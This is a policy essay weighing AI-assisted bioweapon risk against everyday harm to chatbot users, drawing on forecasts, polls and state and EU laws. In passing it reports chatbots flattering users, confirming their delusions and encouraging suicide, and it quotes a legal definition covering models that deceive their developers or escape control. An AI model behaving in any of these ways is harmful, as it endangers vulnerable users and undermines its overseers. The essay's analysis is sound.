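He then supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a known virus and also helps attackers produce satisfactory plans. Without further safeguards, he estimates, the annual probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. His 90% range for the 14,000 figure is 1,200 to 305,000. If AI also helped find new viruses capable of causing an epidemic, expected deaths would reach about 50,000 a year.

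AI would also change who poses most of the risk. Multiplying Righetti's rounded figures for each group shows that biologists with relevant PhDs account for about 70% of the risk without AI, while people with ordinary science degrees account for about 60% with AI. Part of that shift comes from his assumption that more of these graduates would try once they knew they could succeed. Raising only their laboratory success rate to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, but also raising the share willing to try to one in a million takes the total above 100,000. Raising only that share leaves it below 33,000. Righetti's evidence for how many would be willing is among the weakest in his model.

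Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The experts included Rocco Casagrande, who took the test tubes to the White House complex, and Kathleen Vogel, who has written on whether the biological threat is a "phantom menace". Righetti had looked for people who disagreed. Their medians were close to his, but they had read his draft first, which may have pulled their estimates toward his. Some individual ranges didn't overlap.

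| Forecast | Annual risk without the added ability | Annual risk with it | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 0.3% | 1.5%, if AI matches a top virology team on a test | Any human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths |
| Parry and colleagues, median forecaster | 0.3% | 0.7%, if AI raises novices' laboratory success from 5% to 25% | At least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, including from accidents |
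| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0%, if AI helps enough science graduates make a virus and plan an attack | An epidemic started by a lone attacker or very small group |
| Reviewers of Righetti | 0.1% | 0.6%, on the same condition | The same |

Apart from the virology test, the right-hand estimates depend on abilities that no published trial has shown AI to give people. The Boston trial, which used models from mid-2025, found nothing close to Righetti's 10-point increase. His figure of 12,000 extra deaths a year is therefore a forecast of what a future model might do without new safeguards, not an estimate of what current models do.

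The historical record also provides little evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. By a count that Righetti cites, biological terrorism killed nine people in total between 1970 and 2019. If the annual chance of an epidemic had been 0.15% throughout, there would still have been about a 93% chance of seeing none in those 50 years. Even at 1% a year, seeing none would have been more likely than not.

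There seems to be no comparable forecast for chatbot users. OpenAI has estimated how many people show signs of crisis, but the share of deaths caused by chatbots is still a guess. That uncertainty matters less if one accepts Righetti's scenario. Even if 0.5% of the 1.2 million users died each year and chatbots caused every death, the total would be 6,000, half the 12,000 extra deaths in his scenario. Starting instead from the 0.4-point rise in the survey by Parry and colleagues gives at least 400 expected deaths a year, close to the illustrative 300 among users. The ranking therefore depends less on how many user deaths chatbots cause than on whether AI has reached, or soon will reach, the abilities in Righetti's scenario.

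The same forecasters could also estimate the attributable share. Their answers would probably vary as widely as they do for biology, but readers could at least compare the two sets of guesses.

### What a count of deaths leaves out

An expected death toll looks equally precise whether the probability comes from accident records or intuition. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2024 review, described existing studies of how AI affects biological risk as "nascent" and "often speculative in nature". In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists reported that experts still found uplift hard to quantify, partly because biological data are uncertain and results vary from one setting to another. Some people conclude that such an uncertain number should count for little, while others see the uncertainty as a reason for caution. Caution is the better answer when a safeguard imposes little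 burden and a company can relax it later, but it is less convincing when the safeguard would, for example, keep most biologists from using a model for years.

#### Extreme outcomes

Very large disasters can dominate the calculation even when they are very unlikely. In an earlier forecasting tournament, described in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the median superforecaster gave a 0.25% chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2030, and the median expert gave a 1.22% chance. One percent of humanity is about 80 million people, so even the lower figure corresponds to 200,000 expected deaths over the whole period. Those forecasts covered every possible source, including states, and didn't isolate the effect of AI. The superforecasters also thought a non-engineered pathogen was twice as likely to kill that many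 people in the same period.

Righetti's headline figure of 14,000 deaths a year is the median of many simulated estimates, so it doesn't fully reflect the few simulations that are far worse than the rest. For most of his inputs, he assumes a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. If the results follow the same pattern, their average would be roughly four times the median, or nearly 60,000 deaths a year. The average is the correct number to use in an expected-harm calculation, but it depends heavily on the worst cases, which nobody has experienced.

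When the possible death toll is large enough, this reasoning can let a guess outweigh strong evidence. A one-in-10-million chance that everyone on Earth will die equals about 800 expected deaths, more than the 300 in the user example. Nobody can use a survey to distinguish one chance in 10 million from one in a billion, so a company that strictly followed the arithmetic could neglect its users because of a largely made-up number. It seems wiser to use the calculation for outcomes whose probability people can at least argue about, and to treat extinction separately.

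Yet a million deaths in one epidemic may be worse than a million spread over centuries, and expected deaths don't capture that difference either. In the epidemic, hospitals would fail, other patients would go without care, and some governments might not survive.

#### Suffering short of death

Counting only deaths probably leaves out more of the harm to users than of the harm from an attack, because most users whom chatbots hurt survive. About 560,000 ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Suppose that chatbots caused an extra year of serious illness for 5% of them, and that a year of such illness is half as bad as losing a year of life. The harm would equal the loss of 14,000 years of life. If the 300 people who died in the example had an average of 45 years left to live, their deaths would add up to 13,500 lost years. On these invented numbers, including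 illness would about double the estimated harm to users. It would also raise the estimate for a biological attack, because an epidemic would leave survivors with lasting illness.

#### Consent

The victims of an epidemic would have had no say in whether anyone released the model that helped cause it, while adults who use a chatbot accept some risk in return for something they want. This is a reason to give more weight to biological risk, but not a strong one, because few users know what the risk is. A 14-year-old can't meaningfully consent to it, and someone losing touch with reality may be unable to judge it.

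Responsibility, however, is a reason to put the everyday harms first. An attacker who used a chatbot would have made his own decision to kill, whereas a chatbot that tells a user his delusion is true directly harms the company's own customer. Many people think a business owes more to its customers than to the general public. They could consistently believe that bioweapons are the larger risk and that the company should address harm to its users first.

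### What the next dollar would do

Where a company should put its next $10 million depends on how much harm the money would prevent, so the company couldn't decide from a ranking of the two dangers alone, even a reliable one.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a company expects 1,000 deaths from bioweapons and 300 from everyday harms to users, and that each $10 million it spends on either danger halves the remaining expected deaths from that danger. The first $10 million spent on bioweapons would prevent 500 deaths, and the second would prevent 250. A third would prevent only 125, while the first $10 million spent on protecting users would prevent 150. A company trying to prevent as many deaths as possible would therefore spend the third $10 million on users, even though bioweapons started with more than three times as many expected deaths.

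There is little evidence of how much safety measures reduce these risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, experts' median estimate of the risk of an epidemic was 1.25% a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. It fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against attempts to get around safeguards and the law required screening of synthetic DNA orders. That reduction would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year and almost cancel the increase from AI. But it doesn't show how much an AI company could achieve by itself, because some of the measures depend on governments and DNA suppliers. The figures are also experts' forecasts, not measurements of how well safeguards work.

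OpenAI estimates that an update cut undesired replies about suicide by 65%, which is the closest thing to a measured result for users. If deaths fell in the same proportion, the 300 in the example would become 105, but nobody has shown that deaths fall in step with undesired replies.

Participants in discussions reported by the Federation of American Scientists were confident that biological risk can be meaningfully reduced now. Righetti also thinks effective measures already exist. He argues that even tens of thousands of expected deaths a year would call for targeted safeguards rather than drastic ones, which he compares to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars. He adds that society should weigh these safeguards against other health priorities, such as preventing natural pandemics.

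For a company that already runs strong biology classifiers, the next $10 million would probably do more good if spent on protecting users from everyday harms. Another layer of classifiers can't stop someone who switches to an open-weight model, while basic work on user safety, such as finding out what happens to people after a crisis conversation, has hardly begun. Extra money for biology might achieve more outside the chatbot, for example in screening DNA orders. This judgment depends on where the gaps are, so a company with weak biology safeguards should strengthen those first.

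### Whether the two efforts compete

The complaint about priorities is stronger if each dollar or engineer assigned to biology would otherwise go to protecting users from everyday harms. Some specialists clearly can't switch between the two, such as the virologists who decide which questions about viruses are dangerous and the psychiatrists who design responses to people with psychosis. But engineers who build classifiers could work on either problem. So could the people who decide whether to delay a launch, and their attention may be scarcer than money.

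Even if preventing bioweapons and protecting users can compete for a company's resources, they may not do so in practice. A company could do more to protect users by spending less on marketing or releasing a model later, without cutting its biology team. Outsiders can't check whether a trade-off occurs, because the companies haven't disclosed what they spend on either kind of work. Researchers have run experiments on a separate question, whether talk of catastrophe draws the public's attention away from present harms.

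The two efforts may also help each other, since methods for spotting users in distress might later prove useful for biological risks. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *The story of AI might be this* argues that some chatbots still encourage suicide, even though AI companies have had every commercial reason to stop them, because getting AI systems to reliably do what people want is an unsolved scientific problem. If so, progress on that problem would reduce both dangers. It would help less when a model reliably follows an attacker's instructions, and less still when someone has removed the model's safeguards.

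Krawczuk claims that without the field of AI safety there would have been no wave of sycophantic chatbots and no mental-health tragedies linked to them. He argues that people in the field think of a model as a mind whose values must match ours, so developers train it to behave like a person, partly by having people choose the replies they like best. Users then trust it and become attached to it as they would to a person. Haimes agrees with much of this but objects to the word "cause" because mental illness has many causes, and prefers to call chatbots a catalyst.

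This argument is partly right. Training on users' approval did contribute to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. But Krawczuk also says that companies adopted this style of training because it makes chatbots more useful, which is enough to explain the choice without any theory of AI safety. Character.AI built its business on invented personalities because people wanted to talk to them. A company with no interest in catastrophic risk would have had the same commercial reasons to make its chatbot likable.

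### Whether the alarm serves the companies

Some critics suspect that companies stress catastrophe because it is good for business. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says that since its first safety policy, Anthropic has focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from existing technology. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says the company used a "veneer of safety" to market itself.

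Commercial and legal incentives could help explain why companies have written detailed thresholds for biology and much looser rules for users in distress, even if everyone who wrote them was sincere. A model that might help someone build a terrible weapon sounds powerful, and customers and investors pay for powerful models. Warnings about future models also carry less legal risk. A company loses little by saying that its next model might help a terrorist, but families suing it will quote any statement that its current chatbot makes some users worse.

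But the companies have also made their products less useful out of caution, as Anthropic did when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. A company that wanted only publicity could have issued the warning without adding a classifier to block those questions.

Many of the people who worry about AI-assisted bioweapons don't sell AI, including the head of MI5 and several of Righetti's reviewers. They aren't a neutral sample, because people who think biological weapons are a serious danger are more likely to make a career of studying them. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited some of its experts at workshops on AI and biosecurity. But its superforecasters, who had no career in the field to protect, gave similar answers.

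After Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill everyone and mentioned "extinction-level bioweapons", the software engineer Bryan Cantrill replied that such answers "always rely on hand-wavy extrapolation" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is a fair criticism of the evidence for confident claims about extinction. It applies less to Righetti, whose central figure for an epidemic is 2.5 million deaths. He also extrapolates, but he has put his model online so that anyone can see and change the assumptions.

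Companies can also benefit from playing down danger. They earn money by releasing models, so they gain from concluding that the newest one is safe enough to sell. Anthropic reworded its upper biology threshold two weeks before announcing that Mythos 5 hadn't crossed it. If commercial pressure distorts what companies say about biology, they may well exaggerate the danger of AI in general while understating the danger of the model they are about to release.

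## What the public worries about

Only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how to develop and use AI, according to a survey by Anthropic (2026), itself an AI company. Job loss, fraud, misinformation and threats to privacy usually rank near the top when pollsters give Americans a list of dangers from AI. Most Americans also say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

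Neither result shows much about how people view the two risks compared here. A biological attack is only one of many ways AI might threaten humanity, and harm to users in crisis is a small part of what most people mean by everyday harm. In the polls described below, no pollster is known to have asked people to choose between the two risks.

### Job loss, fraud and misinformation

Anthropic's survey is by far the largest. YouGov ran it online between November 1 and December 11, 2025, with 51,993 people aged 16 and over. Respondents read a list of 20 possible harms, flagged the ones that concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Job loss worried 64%, "cognitive dependency" (people becoming unable to think for themselves) worried 56%, and misinformation worried 52%. No other harm worried a majority, but every one worried at least a quarter.

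Between December 2025 and February 2026, JL Partners asked over 3,000 Americans for their three biggest concerns about AI, and fraud was the most common choice. *America's AI Fears Exposed* (2026), an article on the poll, reports that 37% chose AI-powered fraud, 32% inaccurate answers from chatbots and 28% surveillance. Fraud is already a real harm, as the FBI counted nearly $900 million in losses from AI-related crime in a year. Children's safety was the top concern for 14%, but the article's example is sexual images that predators make using AI, so many of the 14% may not have been thinking of teenagers who confide in chatbots.

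*What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a much smaller study by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated 16 concerns one at a time, in random order. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control scored highest, and job loss came fourth. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, came 13th. AI relationships, which included unhealthy dependence on a chatbot, came 15th. The concerns ranked 4th to 15th had such similar scores that the gap between 13th and 15th means little.

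Among these polls, the question closest to the everyday harms discussed here appears in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* topline report (2026). In February and March 2026, 48% of 1,330 adults expected AI to have a negative effect on mental health and well-being over the next ten years, and 17% expected a positive one. But the question is broad, and someone who expects AI to put people out of work might predict worse mental health without thinking about chatbots. When Annenberg asked about other subjects in June and July, 69% expected a negative effect on privacy, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on jobs.

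### Fear for human survival

Soon after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone, several pollsters asked about that danger. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It surveyed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

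Other pollsters got much lower numbers. *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (The Blaze, 2026) reports a poll by the research firm Public First for Politico. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) covers an October poll by Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of registered voters that the magazine The Argument conducted before the summer.

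| Source | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 24–27, 2026; 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| The Blaze | September 13–15, 2026; 2,064 adults | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| The Pulse of NH | October 2026; US adults | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high |
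| Jain | May 29–June 3, 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

These results range from 27% to 73%, but they don't necessarily conflict. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity could reasonably be very concerned and still not call extinction likely. Polls with similar answer choices got similar results. In the Politico poll, 37% called the risk significant or almost certain, and in the ABC poll, 33% called it high. Opinion may also have changed between June and September, but the polls' wording differs too much to tell.

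Quinnipiac also found that 52% of people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Quinnipiac reports these as shares of all Americans, so they include people who weren't concerned about human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, in which most worried that AI would harm people on its own and even more worried that people would use it to harm others. Respondents to Anthropic's survey also cited terrorism, surveillance and criminal use more often than AI "going rogue".

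Concern about humans using AI to do harm could cover bank fraud and cyberattacks as well as biological attacks, so it doesn't by itself show public support for more work on biological weapons. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten adults thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. The question didn't specify biological weapons, and many respondents may have had hacking in mind. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, the largest share for any danger reported.

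The choice Quinnipiac offered respondents leaves out harm to users. A chatbot that tells someone his delusion is true is neither being used as a weapon nor attacking humanity on its own. A respondent most worried about a case like Adam Raine's would have had no suitable answer.

### How the form of the question changes the ranking

Job loss came first on Anthropic's list and fourth on Clearer Thinking's. It came third in a poll reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because the choices there included the effects of data centers' electricity use. Higher electricity costs were the biggest concern for 29%, blackouts for 24% and job loss for 21%. Respondents to the other polls may have cared just as much about their electricity bills, but those polls didn't offer that choice.

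Clearer Thinking's list includes neither biological weapons nor mental-health crises. Annenberg's 13 subjects included mental health but no weapons. The text of Anthropic's announcement mentions terrorism but gives only some of the 20 harms, so it is unclear whether respondents saw either risk by name. A poll can therefore rank superintelligence below scams without showing that people care more about everyday harms than about catastrophes, because the catastrophe they fear most may not have been on the list.

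Poll results also depend on how many answers each person can give. Suppose everyone in a country fears job loss most and biological weapons second. Biological weapons would get 0% if each person could name only one fear, but 100% if each named three. Anthropic let people flag as many harms as they liked and counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried", whereas JL Partners allowed only three choices. Anthropic's 64% for job loss and JL Partners' 37% for fraud therefore don't show that more people fear losing work than fear fraud.

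In the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) for the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, 63% of 1,800 registered voters agreed in December 2025 that AI would expose young people to harmful content online. Agree-or-disagree questions like this tend to get high agreement because respondents don't have to choose between priorities. "Harmful content" could also mean many things, from violent videos to a chatbot's advice about self-harm.

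Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* quotes people who described their concerns in their own words, and Republicans, Democrats and independents all brought up job loss. Such open-ended answers are useful for finding out what is already on people's minds, but less useful for measuring concern about rare events, since someone who rarely thinks about pandemics may still want the government to prevent them.

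The same problem affects questions about policy. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted companies to slow down. Apparently, many people who would accept a pause prefer a milder option when offered one.

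### Worry about society and worry about oneself

People tend to expect AI to be worse for society than for themselves. In Clearer Thinking's study, 55% were highly concerned about its effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. Only 2.4% worried more about themselves than about society. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller difference from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. In that survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 31% expected a negative effect on themselves.

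The gap is larger for jobs. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports an earlier Quinnipiac poll, in which 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities but only 30% feared for their own job. Part of such a gap can arise because the sample includes people without jobs. In Annenberg's spring survey, 29% of adults worried about losing their job or some of their hours, but another 30% weren't working. Among those with a job, about 41% worried.

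If asked about themselves, few people would probably report worry about either risk. Hardly anyone expects to die in a biological attack, and few people who feel well expect a chatbot to make them delusional. Gottfried and colleagues found that 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship. Only 5% of adults said using chatbots hurt their happiness, and 8% said it helped. For relationships, 7% said it hurt and 6% said it helped.

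Those percentages are less reassuring than they look because they include the half or so of adults who don't use chatbots. Among users, roughly one in ten said chatbots hurt their happiness, and one in seven said chatbots hurt their relationships. People also can't report harms they haven't noticed. For example, someone who believes a chatbot has revealed a hidden truth to them might well tell a pollster that it has improved their life.

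Anthropic's results on dependence point to the same difficulty. About a fifth of the people who worried about cognitive dependency said that losing access to AI tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry about it. The people who relied most on AI were therefore less likely to worry about depending on it. Anthropic asked about thinking for oneself, not emotional attachment, but if attachment follows a similar pattern, general polls underrate the harm to heavy users. The pattern could also be harmless if regular users have learned from experience that they have little to fear.

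### Other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% were equally concerned and excited. About half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned, compared with 16% in South Korea.

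This question measures a general attitude, and a South Korean who is excited about AI at work may still want strict rules about pathogens. But the answers do suggest that American polls are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere, even on the broadest questions. To compare opinion on biological weapons or users in crisis, researchers would need to ask about each by name, in the same words, in every country.

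### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

Critics of AI safety often say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm that is already happening. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

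Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger to humanity. Others read headlines about its present effects on society, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its potential benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how concerned participants were about both catastrophic and immediate risks. If the critics were right, people who had just read about catastrophe should have been less concerned about immediate harms.

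Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but they stayed highly concerned about immediate harms, and much more so than about catastrophic ones. The samples were large enough that a big drop in concern about immediate harms would have been hard to miss. Because participants were randomly assigned to headlines, differences between the groups can't easily explain the result.

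This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at whichever danger they heard about last. It is weaker evidence about attention in ordinary life, because Hoes and Gilardi asked everyone about immediate harms, which reminded people that those harms exist. A newspaper reader gets no such reminder after an article about extinction. Reading a few headlines is also very different from following months of coverage. Because the experiments dealt with harms such as discrimination, they don't directly show how people would respond to stories about users in crisis.

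The result has even less bearing on budgets and laws. People can worry more about biological weapons without worrying less about suicidal teenagers, but work on the two problems could still compete for engineers' time or for time in legislative hearings.

### What moves people to act

The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* makes a different argument, that advocates should begin with concrete harms because those move people to act. Hoes and Gilardi's result is compatible with this, because warnings about extinction may be a poor way to win support even if they don't reduce concern about other harms.

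Jain's poll gives the argument some support. Although 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters believed that extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two. For most people who held this belief, it apparently didn't affect their political priorities. They may think that extinction can't be prevented or is far away, or they may have said "likely" without giving it much thought.

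Concrete harms haven't made AI a leading issue either. Majorities in several polls worry about job loss, a very concrete danger, but the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) found in January that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance. AI had risen more than any other issue over the previous year, but a survey like this can't show whether concern about jobs, extinction or something else caused the rise.

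The warnings of AI catastrophe in September 2026 reached most Americans, but they don't seem to have changed many people's general opinion of AI. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20. In the poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 55% thought slowing down would be good. But 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, a change small enough to be due to chance. Quinnipiac likewise found that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had barely changed since March.

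A warning about extinction could change what people want from the government without changing what they think of chatbots, so general opinion may be the wrong measure. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, reported by Boston 25 News, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers. People seem to want the government to address both the distant danger and the familiar one, as one would expect from Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

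Advocates may also find that telling people about more dangers doesn't make them more worried. Clearer Thinking measured participants' general concern before and after they read descriptions of all 16 dangers, and found no increase. Most participants were already fairly concerned, and probably few of the dangers were entirely new to them.

None of these studies measured whether people took any action. A better test would randomly assign people to read about a bereaved family, a possible AI-assisted epidemic or an unrelated subject, and then invite them to write to a legislator or donate some of their payment for taking part. It could also measure which policies they supported, because the story that raises the most money might increase support only for measures against the harm it describes. For example, a parent's account of a child's death may strongly increase support for protecting young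 users without increasing support for DNA screening.

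## What governments have done about each risk

Governments have mostly dealt with the two risks in separate laws. Laws on catastrophic misuse require developers of the most powerful models to write down how they will prevent a disaster and to report one if it happens. Laws on harm to users set out what companies must do when someone talks to a chatbot about suicide. California has passed one of each, and only its chatbot law gives injured people a new right to sue.

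American states have written most of these laws because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. The Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI developers, and the Congress that meets in January 2027 may override some of the state laws.

### Laws on catastrophic misuse

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York finalized its RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as sharing a core template. The laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of the duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

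The three laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk. The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

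The words "single incident" exclude most harm to chatbot users. If a chatbot contributed to 1,000 suicides in a year, they would count under the law as 1,000 separate incidents, none of them catastrophic. The definition also excludes information that people can find in much the same form without an AI model, so uplift is part of the definition.

The European Union's AI Act works in a similar way but starts at a lower level of computing power and allows much larger fines.

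| Law | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
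| Illinois, SB 315 (mostly from January 2028) | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Auditor, state emergency agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, for models presumed to pose systemic risk (over 10²⁵ operations) | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

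None of the state laws sets an acceptable level of risk. A developer chooses its own capability thresholds and safeguards, describes them in a safety framework, and must then follow it. A company that breaks its framework can now be fined, but it can also rewrite the framework. SB 53 would allow a change like Anthropic's rewording of its upper biology threshold, as long as the company published the change and a justification within 30 days.

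The duty to report incidents is also narrow. A "critical safety incident" generally involves either actual harm, such as an injury after someone steals a model, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The five cases of suspicious biological research that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 probably wouldn't qualify, because nobody was hurt. New York's deadline is 72 hours and California's is 15 days, but neither state would require a company to report an attempt it had stopped, even though such attempts are likely to be the most useful warning anyone gets about biological weapons.

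New York could fix this without a new law. The state's new office can write rules that require additional reporting, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and has adequate internal controls, so a company that faithfully followed a weak framework could still receive a good report.

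The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer just over the revenue threshold would pay at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a first violation, and the largest developers would pay a far smaller share. Bad publicity and the risk of a lawsuit after a disaster probably matter more to them. Smaller developers of frontier models also have to publish basic information and report incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to do so. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk in the future and that the state might then need another law.

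The EU's AI Act doesn't sharply separate the two risks. Its definition of systemic risk includes widespread harm to public health, which could in principle cover a chatbot that made many users ill. The Act's code of practice names four risks that developers should always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A chatbot that reinforces a user's delusions without anyone intending it to doesn't clearly fall under any of the four.

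### Laws on chatbots and their users

California's SB 243, which the governor signed two weeks after SB 53, covers chatbots based on what they do, not on how much computing went into them. *Companion chatbots* (LegiScan, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. ChatGPT has many practical uses, but some users are deeply attached to it, so it seems to meet the definition.

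California bars companies from offering a companion chatbot unless they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexual content.

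SB 243 covers only part of the harm described earlier. It has no specific rule about psychosis, mania or emotional reliance, even though OpenAI tracks all three. Its protections for minors apply only when a company knows a user's age, which gives the company a reason not to find out. A company could also follow the rule on referrals and still fail the user, and Matthew Raine says his son did see hotline messages.

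From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. These counts will be hard to interpret. If a company's referrals double, more of its users may be in crisis, its classifier may have improved, or it may be showing hotline numbers to people who don't need them. The counts also won't show whether anyone called. An earlier version of the bill required outside audits, but lawmakers replaced them with self-reporting and the bill lost some of its supporters as a result, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

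Anyone injured because a company broke the law can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The $1,000 minimum mainly helps people with less serious injuries that are hard to put a dollar value on, since a bereaved family's losses would be far larger. Every plaintiff still has to show that the violation caused an injury, so courts must again consider what would have happened without the chatbot.

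New York has had a similar law on AI companions since November 2025. It requires a response to suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the companion isn't human, but only the attorney general can enforce it. US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the GUARD Act, which would go much further by barring companies from offering AI companions to minors and requiring them to verify users' ages.

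China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 called for a human to take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide, and for the company to contact a guardian or another designated person. Clinicians recommend a "warm handoff", and this approach is much closer to one than giving the user a hotline number. But it would be expensive, and some users might stop confiding in a chatbot that could call their parents.

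### Why the laws take different forms

Liability can work reasonably well when a chatbot harms its user. The victim is identifiable, the family may have the transcripts, and a court can order the company to pay. If companies expect to pay for the harm they cause, they have a reason to prevent it, and the government doesn't have to decide in advance exactly how.

The threat of a lawsuit works much less well for a catastrophe. If a court awarded $10 million for each death, an epidemic that killed a million people would cost the responsible company $10 trillion. If the company could pay at most $500 billion before going bankrupt, it would have only a twentieth of the incentive it should have. At the same rate, the 300 user deaths in the earlier example would cost $3 billion, which the largest AI companies could pay. Victims of an epidemic would also have trouble proving that a particular chatbot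 had helped start it. So it makes sense for laws on catastrophic risk to require plans and reports beforehand.

But I don't think this fully justifies the difference between the laws. Lawsuits over chatbots usually begin after someone has died, and they take years. Plans and outside checks could prevent some of those deaths. An audit would arguably be more informative for everyday harms than for biological weapons, because an auditor could sample thousands of real conversations and count how many went wrong, whereas there are no biological attacks to count. Yet California removed audits from its chatbot bill, while Illinois added them to its law on catastrophic risk.

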